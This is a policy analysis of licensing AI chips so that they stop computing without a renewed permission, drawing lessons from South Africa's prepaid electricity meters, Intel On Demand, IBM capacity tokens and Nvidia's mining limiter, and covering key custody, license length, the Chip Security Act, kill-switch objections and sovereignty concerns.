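About 70 million prepaid electricity meters follow the Standard Transfer Specification (STS), which more than 500 utilities use, according to Kelly in Infrastructure News. The customer pays at a shop or in a banking app, receives a 20-digit number called a token, and types it into the meter. Without needing a connection, the meter decrypts the token with a secret key that the utility's vending system can also work out, checks the result and adds the electricity to the customer's credit. Each token works only once and in only one meter, according to *Prepayment Operation*, a guide from Eskom, South Africa's state-owned power company.

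The token corresponds to a chip's license, the credit to its usage allowance, and the switch to the mechanism that halts it. As with a chip, no payee checks that use is correctly subtracted from the credit.

To prevent a token from being used twice, the vending system gives each one an identifier that records the minute it was created, counted from 1 January 1993. Buffalo City, a South African municipality, explains that a meter stores the last 50 identifiers and rejects any token that is already on the list or older than the oldest one there. A household that buys one token on Monday and another on Tuesday can therefore enter Tuesday's first and still use Monday's afterwards. Petrie's firmware design for chips is stricter because it accepts licenses only in order.

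The more forgiving rule needs more memory. The meter has to store a list of 50 identifiers of 24 bits each, or 1,200 bits in total, and rewrite it after every purchase. A chip with a few dozen blank fuses couldn't keep such a list. The list also needs protection from rollback.

### The day the identifiers ran out

A 24-bit number can count 16,777,216 minutes, or about 31.9 years, so the identifier would return to zero on 24 November 2024. Meters everywhere would then reject new tokens as decades old. The Government of Niue's *Update on prepay power meters* warned residents that all prepay meters on the Pacific island would stop working that day without an upgrade.

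The Standard Transfer Specification Association, which maintains the standard, had utilities issue special tokens that moved the starting date forward and cleared each meter's list of used identifiers. Clearing the list alone would have let customers reuse tokens from old receipts, so the special tokens also gave each meter a new key that made the old tokens useless. Customers had to type two 20-digit codes into their meters to make the change.

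Chip licenses would have the same problem if the chip's record of used licenses filled up and had to be cleared. Every license the chip had ever used would work again unless the issuer changed the key at the same time.

Eskom (2025) reports that it recoded 7.2 million prepaid meters. In the process, it found about 2.2 million "zero buyers", customers who had either tampered with their meters or bought tokens from illegal sellers. Eskom had reduced that number by almost 900,000 by the end of its financial year. The recoding was technically necessary, but it worked rather like the deadline by which a PayOff wallet has to synchronise with the central bank. Every meter needed new codes, so customers who had stopped dealing with Eskom became easier to find.

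### Genuine tokens that nobody had paid for

A meter can check whether a token is genuine and unused, but not whether anyone paid the utility for it. Eskom used to sell tokens through offline vending machines, and criminals sold tokens from lost or stolen machines, which became known as ghost vending. MyBroadband's *Eskom prepaid electricity system breached* (2024) explains that Eskom introduced an online system in 2008 to stop this. A central server would create every token, and approved sellers would have to connect to it.

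In December 2024, Eskom disclosed that somebody had used the online system to create illegal tokens in bulk. The company concluded that some of its staff must have colluded with outsiders. The meters accepted the tokens because a genuine vending system had produced them with the right keys.

The new meter keys should at least have cancelled any illegal tokens made for the old ones. But MyBroadband reports that the culprits had created tokens for meters with the new keys too. Eskom admits it can't reliably estimate how many illegal tokens exist or how many of them customers have already used (Mawson, 2026, *Eskom's R30bn profit can't outrun R6bn electricity theft*). In its 2025 report, Eskom was still looking for a way to block 600-kilowatt-hour tokens that the culprits had already generated.

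Moving from many vending machines to one server made stealing a machine pointless, but it also let a single breach affect far more meters. According to Mawson, the compromised system could create tokens for Eskom's customers and for those of municipalities that used its platform. Eskom has since restricted access to the system, suspended the employees it suspects, and handed management of the encryption keys back to the STS Association. Engineering News' *Eskom reports major gains in containing online vending system breach* quotes Eskom as saying that fraud had fallen to "very low levels of activity", and SAnews' *'No new breaches' on Eskom vending system* (2026) reports its assurance that there have been no new breaches. Both claims are Eskom's own, and even if they are true, they don't mean that the tokens already in circulation have been cancelled.

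Chip licensing would have the same weak point. Petrie warns that an attacker could get an employee of a chip manufacturer to add a backdoor or produce altered firmware. A corrupt employee at the regulator could also sign unapproved licenses, and the chips would accept them. If those licenses were the type issued in advance, they would keep working after the regulator discovered the fraud, as the 600-kilowatt-hour tokens do.

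### Electricity that never reaches the meter

A customer can also avoid the whole system by running a wire around the meter. The meter still checks tokens correctly and subtracts whatever passes through it, but the electricity bypasses it. For a chip, this would violate the honest-meter assumption, and improving the license check would not help.

Eskom estimates such losses by taking the electricity that enters its distribution network and subtracting what it sells and an estimate of what the wires lose as heat. In the year to March 2025, the network lost 20.5 terawatt-hours, of which 14.9 were "non-technical losses", which include bypassed meters, illegal connections, illegal tokens and billing errors. These non-technical losses were about 7.6% of the electricity entering the network.

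McLeod (2026), in *The R45-billion missing from Eskom's income statement*, puts the following year's theft at 13.1 terawatt-hours and the unbilled revenue at R29 billion, whereas Mawson gives a loss of R6.6 billion for that year. The two amounts probably differ because they are based on different prices for the electricity. Eskom, in its 2025 report, valued the losses at the cost of generating the electricity from coal and said the lost revenue was much greater. None of these figures shows how much of the loss came from illegal tokens and how much from wiring.

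Some places are far worse than the national average. At Johannesburg's utility, City Power, non-technical losses were 20.85% of the electricity it bought in 2024/25 (Mawson, 2026, *City Power’s electricity theft crackdown faces data problem*). *97% of Tshepisong's 12k electricity customers not paying legally, City Power says* (Selane, 2026) describes an area where hardly anyone was paying.

The easiest sign of a bypass to spot is a customer who has power but buys no tokens. City Power audited 40,000 customers who had switched to prepaid meters and weren't buying tokens. It now wants software to monitor purchases in near-real time, but experts told Mawson that data alone can't separate theft from legitimate changes. A customer may have stopped buying tokens because the house is empty, so someone has to visit and check.

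Visits are difficult too. Eskom says its installation teams have met intimidation and violence, and it missed its latest target of 800,000 new smart meters by 24%. Both utilities have resorted to measures against whole neighbourhoods. Eskom cuts supply to areas where bypassed meters and overloaded equipment are common. City Power won't switch restored equipment back on until 80% of an area's customers are buying electricity properly.

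These measures are possible because a power company has to keep supplying electricity. It can measure how much flows into a neighbourhood and turn it off at the substation. But the maker of an AI chip hands over all the chip's computing power when it sells the chip, and after that it can only withhold permission to use it.

South Africa's long-term answer is to replace disconnected meters with smart meters that report electricity use, help to detect illegal tokens, and let Eskom disconnect a customer remotely. Ross Anderson, a security engineer who helped to develop the STS, accepted that unique tickets and online devices could stop people from copying tickets. But he warned in *Security Engineering* that this makes a system fragile, because people may be unable to use it when the network fails. An air-gapped data centre can't adopt online metering without ceasing to be air-gapped.

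### Intel On Demand

Intel On Demand is the nearest commercial precedent for loading a license onto a high-end processor. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* describes a plan to sell server processors and then charge extra to activate accelerators already built into them. Accelerators are circuits for particular kinds of work.

To unlock a feature, the customer's software gave the processor a certificate containing a key, then a signed activation file. The processor used the key to check the file, stored the new setting in its own permanent memory and made the feature available after a restart. Intel also added a metering function that let the processor produce a "meter certificate" showing how much the customer had used the unlocked features, so that a seller could charge for use instead of selling a one-time activation.

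Offline Licensing would require more than this. An activation file only turned on an optional extra, and a customer who never bought one still had a fully working processor. The meter recorded use for billing and did not limit it.

HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that Intel offered On Demand on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors but not on the later Xeon 6 series. Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025, ending development there. TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go hardware upgrades* says Intel gave little public explanation, and attributes the program's end to customers' refusal to pay for features already in the processors they owned.

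So the product seems to have failed commercially, and its end is weak evidence of how secure the license check was. Few customers had reason to attack it, because they could do without the extra features or buy a different processor. Someone who needs thousands of AI chips to train a model may not have either option.

Intel could also drop On Demand without switching off anybody's server, but if an issuer abandoned a renewable chip license scheme, every chip under it would eventually stop working.

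### Mainframe capacity tokens

For many years, IBM has sold temporary capacity on its mainframes, large computers that banks, airlines and governments use for work such as processing payments. IBM installs more processors than the customer has paid to use, and the machine's built-in code keeps the extra ones idle. Under On/Off Capacity on Demand, a customer can turn some of them on for a busy period.

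A customer can pay by buying capacity tokens in advance. IBM issues a record for the customer's machine, the customer installs it, and the machine subtracts tokens for each day the extra capacity is on. One type of token covers one MSU, IBM's unit of processing capacity, for one day. If a bank buys 1,000 of these tokens and turns on an extra 200 MSUs for its year-end accounts, it uses 200 tokens a day, so they last five days.

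Much like a licensed AI chip, the IBM machine is in the customer's own data centre, and its limit depends on a record it keeps locally. But the technical lock is only part of the arrangement. Before using the service, the customer signs a contract. The customer also agrees not to get around the limits in the machine's code, and sends IBM usage data. IBM provides repairs, updates and replacement parts that the customer relies on, so its engineers regularly work on the machine.

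A bank that broke the lock would save some money on a few days of computing, but it would risk a lawsuit, the loss of support for the computer that runs its accounts, and questions from its own auditors. IBM doesn't appear to publish figures on customers who cheat, so the system's long use is better evidence that the arrangement works commercially than that the lock could withstand a determined attack.

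### Nvidia's mining limit

In 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers couldn't find any. Nvidia responded by deliberately making some new gaming cards slow at mining Ethereum, then the most popular cryptocurrency to mine on graphics cards, without slowing them in games. It sold separate cards to miners. Owners eventually defeated the limit, with help from a driver that Nvidia had released without it.

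The limit had to recognise one kind of work and slow only that. Petrie considers this harder than stopping all work, as Offline Licensing can. The distinction is fair, but Offline Licensing would still be vulnerable to a mistake by the manufacturer. If one signed firmware release had a flaw, owners who had not updated past that release could exploit the flaw indefinitely, so Petrie recommends testing every release thoroughly.

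Nvidia has also tried to separate its markets by contract. O'Gara and colleagues report that customers have bought large numbers of gaming cards and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. The cards were cheaper than the data-centre versions, and Nvidia had no routine way to find out how customers used them. IBM's contracts are more effective because IBM stays connected to the machine.

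### Why the results differed

The table compares the four systems on what an owner could gain, who could check, and how far a single failure could reach.

| System | Owner's gain from cheating | Checks outside the device | Reach of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid electricity meters | Free electricity every day | Purchase records, network measurements and visits | One home for a bypass; several utilities' customers for the vending breach |
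| Intel On Demand | Optional features without the fee | Ordinary business contracts | No widely reported break before Intel dropped it |
| IBM capacity tokens | A few days of extra computing | Contract, usage data and regular servicing | No widely reported break |
| Nvidia's mining limit | More mining income from every card | Almost none after the sale | Any affected card that could run the released driver |

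The two limits that many people broke were the ones that cost owners money every day. McLeod's figures imply a price of about R2.20 per kilowatt-hour, so an illegal 600-kilowatt-hour token was worth around R1,300 to a household. A miner earned more from every hour a card ran at full speed. An AI developer that removed a limit would also gain continuously, and from far more expensive equipment.

Contracts and audits help when the owner is a known business with something to lose. A large AI company that leases a data centre and needs new chips every year is much like IBM's customers, because it depends on its supplier and inspectors could locate it. A smuggler is more like the miners, who had no further dealings with Nvidia after buying their cards.

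The electricity meters also suggest that an attack may be intolerable even if the attacker has to repeat it on every device. Bypassing one meter does not affect any other, but bypassing became common because it is cheap and needs only ordinary electrical skills. Physical attacks on an AI chip are much harder, and a failed attempt could destroy the chip. This difficulty and risk would protect chips only until someone found an easier method.

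## Who would issue the licenses, and does any rule require them?

Eskom, Intel and IBM each issued permissions for equipment they had supplied. With AI chips, the manufacturer, the government that wants a limit and the owner may be in three different countries, so it is less obvious who should issue the licenses. As of 5 December 2026, no American law or export rule requires a chip license, and the bills closest to passing are about where chips go rather than how much they compute.

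### Who should hold the signing key?

Whoever holds the private signing key can license any chip that contains the matching public key. The chipmaker would be the most convenient holder, because it already has servers that could deliver licenses and records of its chips. Petrie advises against this because refusing a license could bring the chipmaker bad publicity, which gives it a conflict of interest. In Petrie's plan, a regulator decides which licenses to grant and signs them, and the chipmaker only delivers them.

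Under the firmware design, the chipmaker could still override the regulator. It signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key, so it could release a version with a different key or with no license check. Both the regulator's private key for signing licenses and the chipmaker's private key for signing firmware would need protection, and the regulator would control only the first.

Petrie doesn't say which regulator should decide. For exported American chips, the obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which already handles export licenses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes an international council that would set the terms for chip exports and leave national agencies to apply them. If chip licensing worked the same way, with each agency holding its own key, a government that left the agreement could keep licensing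 the chips on its territory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar weakness in shared export controls, which are hard to protect against a country that later breaks away.

Several states could instead sign jointly, as in Petrie's suggested defence against a stolen key. If a license needs *k* signatures from a group of *n* regulators, a thief has to steal *k* keys to forge one. But *n* − *k* + 1 regulators can block every license by refusing to sign or by losing their keys. With three regulators, the choices are:

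| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Regulators needed to block every license |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 3 |
| Any two | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures makes it harder to approve a chip improperly and easier to shut one down. Two rival blocs would be uncomfortable with either available rule, because requiring both signatures lets each bloc stop the other's chips, and requiring only one lets each license its own chips without limit.

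### A stolen key and a destroyed key

If somebody stole the regulator's private key under the firmware design, the chipmaker could release new firmware with a new public key. Honest owners would install it, but an owner with forged licenses would have no reason to, because the old firmware would keep accepting them. In Petrie's later design, the public key is part of the chip's wiring and can't be replaced, though using a different key for each batch of chips would limit the damage.

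Petrie doesn't discuss what would happen if the key were destroyed, and there seems to be no published plan for it. Chips would keep working until their licenses ran out and then stop, even if their owners had followed every rule. If the public key were stored in firmware, the chipmaker could again supply a new one, provided it acted before too many chips had stopped. If the public key were built into the wiring, the chips would be permanently useless.

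The usual precaution against losing a signing key is to keep backup copies, but each copy could be stolen. Requiring any two of three keys handles both problems fairly well, because the system still works if one key is stolen or lost. Even so, the signing offices would be an attractive target in a war, because destroying enough keys would eventually stop every licensed chip.

### How long should a license last?

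A chip that receives no new license can't distinguish a regulator's refusal from a broken cable, so any extra tolerance for disconnection delays a cutoff by the same amount of time. An operator with 20 days of licenses in hand can keep working for 20 days without contact with the regulator, but a regulator that wants to stop it must also wait 20 days.

The table applies this to a site with 10,000 of the chips from the earlier example, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% utilization. In this scenario, the regulator refuses renewal just after every chip has loaded a license, and the operator has no spare licenses.

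| License length | Deliveries a year | Longest outage or cutoff delay | Operations before the site stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| 7 days | 52 | 7 days | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 30 days | 12 | 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | 4 | 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 |

With 30-day licenses, the site could complete a run at the EU's 10^25 threshold after the regulator had decided to stop it. One-day licenses would prevent that, but an air-gapped site would need a new one delivered every day, and a failure at the regulator's office could halt thousands of lawful operators by the next morning.

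Each license names a single chip, so the regulator can vary how long licenses last. It could give 90 days to a small, isolated hospital system and a week to a cluster large enough for frontier training. Export policy already treats trusted buyers differently. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the Validated End User program, which since 2007 has let approved foreign buyers receive certain controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment, as long as they accept monitoring.

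On chips already sold, the number of spare fuses might determine how long licenses last anyway, since a chip with few spare fuses could support only long licenses.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, goes further than any other American bill in regulating chips after export. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several ways to confirm that chips are where they should be. Auditors could visit the site, or an American company that controls the chips could certify that none are missing. The chips could also answer a "ping" from a trusted server at a known location. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the ping must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away.

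Location checks don't measure how much a chip computes. A chip could pass every check while training a model that a treaty prohibited. An air-gapped chip couldn't answer a ping from outside, so its owner would have to rely on audits or certification.

The bill could lead to further requirements later. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the bill, the Commerce Department would have a year to study other mechanisms, including tamper prevention and "workload verification" (checking what kind of work a chip is doing). If Commerce found extra measures appropriate, it could require them within another two years.

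Those measures probably couldn't include chip licenses. The campaign group CAIS Action Fund supports the bill, and its publication *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill may be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A license check that halts the chip would surely count as such a mechanism. The group also says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but this overstates the clause, which, as quoted, only says that the bill doesn't require them. A chipmaker could still add one voluntarily.

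Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and one of the bill's sponsors, said in a talk published as *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* that smuggled chips should face "some sort of licensing mechanism" that makes them stop working. He said the bill includes a study of additional measures but does not mandate them.

### Where the bills and export rules stand

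The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office, it was one of three chip bills set to join the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

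On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach all three measures to the defense bill. Congress hadn't yet passed the package, and its wording could differ from the earlier drafts.

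| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it would do, or does |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Cleared to join the defence bill | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported AI chips |
| AI Overwatch Act | Cleared to join the defence bill | Bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and target Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad |
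| MATCH Act | Cleared to join the defence bill | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed the Senate in May 2026 | Reward people who report illegal exports |
| January 2026 rule on the H200 | In force | Let Commerce consider sales of this older Nvidia chip to China case by case |

The details of the whistleblower bill come from Senator Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

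The H200 rule replaced a presumption that Commerce would refuse such sales. It sets conditions on the buyer, the number of chips and independent testing before shipment. The rule therefore limits how many chips China can buy, but it does not require chips to count their work or stop running after they arrive. The rule may matter little for now, because Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s.

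### Kill switches and backdoors

In August 2025, Nvidia published a statement opposing any requirement to build an off-switch into its chips. The company said its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025).

Offline Licensing partly answers this, because it doesn't need a secret way into the chip or a remote "off" command, and its design could be public. Supporters also argue that similar mechanisms are already common. CNAS (2024) points out that hardware in the iPhone blocks unauthorised apps, and that Google uses hardware to verify remotely that the chips in its data centres haven't been compromised. Unlike an iPhone, though, a licensed chip would stop working if its permission weren't renewed. Nvidia is right that any mechanism able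 to halt a chip could also halt it by mistake, or because of an attack on the license issuer. Petrie recommends rewards for researchers who find flaws and review by auditors with no ties to chipmakers, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

Nvidia has become more willing to track its chips. In December 2025 it offered customers software that shows where their processors are. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that the software had no kill switch. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress, Nvidia made the software mandatory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the software, called Fleet Intelligence, supplies records for BIS audits and covers more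 than 100,000 data-centre processors. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

The chip industry has also sent mixed signals about feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. They were discussing how to locate chips, which doesn't mean Nvidia has agreed to stop chips from working.

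### Sovereignty

A country that bought chips licensed from Washington would depend on Washington to keep its data centres running. China has already objected to much less than that. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials warned the company against adding tracking features. Nvidia issued its statement against kill switches within days of the summons, so it was addressing Chinese customers as well as American lawmakers.

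Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, take this distrust seriously. They propose an international body to agree on an open design, with inspectors from each major bloc present in the factories. The inspectors would test a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If someone had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance of sampling at least one would be

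1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

With 10,000 altered devices, it would be above 99.99%. Both figures assume that the tests recognise every altered device they examine.

If the blocs couldn't agree on a design, each could build its own guarantee processor, and every chip could carry both and lock down whenever they gave conflicting results. This would stop either bloc from secretly letting its own chips break the rules, but either processor could cause a lockdown, which is the same drawback as requiring both signatures on a license. Aarne and Petrie see a related danger in letting one bloc build the processor for the other's chips, since the builder could deliberately put flaws in the licensing mechanism that let it restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

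The FlexHEG "baseline ruleset" of uses that are always permitted seems a better answer to this fear, although it wouldn't let a country train frontier models after a dispute.

### Civil liberties

By refusing a chip license, or just not replying, a regulator can stop equipment that somebody already owns and may depend on, whereas refusing an export license prevents a sale. An owner who thought the refusal was unlawful could go to court, but a seven-day license would probably run out before the first hearing. A government could abuse this power against a newspaper or an opposition party that ran its own AI systems. Longer licenses would give courts time to act, but they would also delay the cutoff when the danger was real.

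Privacy is easier to protect. Petrie's license counts clock cycles, which reveal nothing about the data or the program, and Petrie argues that owners would probably prefer occasional reporting to giving regulators remote access. The application form could be more intrusive than the chip, since Petrie would let regulators ask about the owner, the location and the purpose of the work. In defense of the Chip Security Act, CAIS Action Fund says that ping-based location checks don't enable government surveillance either, but that argument doesn't address the power to withhold a license.

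### Lost sales

Some industry groups fear that controls built into American chips would drive foreign buyers to competitors. Supporters reply that the controls could let American companies sell more. The subtitle of RAND's 2024 working paper mentions "technical solutions to exempt items" from export restrictions, and Petrie similarly suggests that chipmakers might accept licensing if it opened markets now closed to them. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes such an arrangement in detail, with Offline Licensing as one way to enforce the conditions. According to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, companies that support the Chip Security Act also dispute that it would hurt exports. The Act's backers say that chips could go to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that they would be sent on to China.

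The reply is fairly convincing for Malaysia, where a buyer may have to choose between a tracked chip and a long wait for an export license, but much weaker for China. According to Faisal, Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there last quarter, so it has a large market to regain. But the Chinese government questioned the H20 over alleged backdoors, so it is unlikely to welcome a chip that stops working without American approval.

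Licenses would also restrict buyers more than location checks do. A buyer who lets Nvidia see where a chip is might still refuse a chip that needs permission every week to run, and no chipmaker has tested the market for such chips.

### How soon could licensing start?

In 2024, Petrie estimated that a sturdier version of the firmware would follow the first proof of concept within about three months, and that new hardware could replace the firmware in two to four years. To cover chips already sold, Petrie suggests that governments could make the update compulsory or, failing that, that owners who refused it could lose their warranty or favourable treatment when applying to buy more chips.

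The timetable in PolicyRisk's summary is slower. If that version became law at the end of December 2026, chips would need location checks by mid-2027, Commerce would finish its study by the end of 2027, and any further mechanisms could become compulsory by the end of 2029. Owners would then have to replace their older chips, which *Technical Options* estimates would take 2.7 to 3.9 years in frontier AI development. Even if Commerce decided to require licenses and the kill-switch clause allowed it, they wouldn't cover most frontier computing until late 2032 or 2033.

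*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that the main obstacle to governing AI through hardware is persuading chipmakers to take part, not technical feasibility. That claim fits location checks, which Nvidia already offers in software, but it is too optimistic about licensing, which still has no working prototype. The two obstacles are connected because an H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Outside researchers can't try a license check on a real H100 until Nvidia decides to help.
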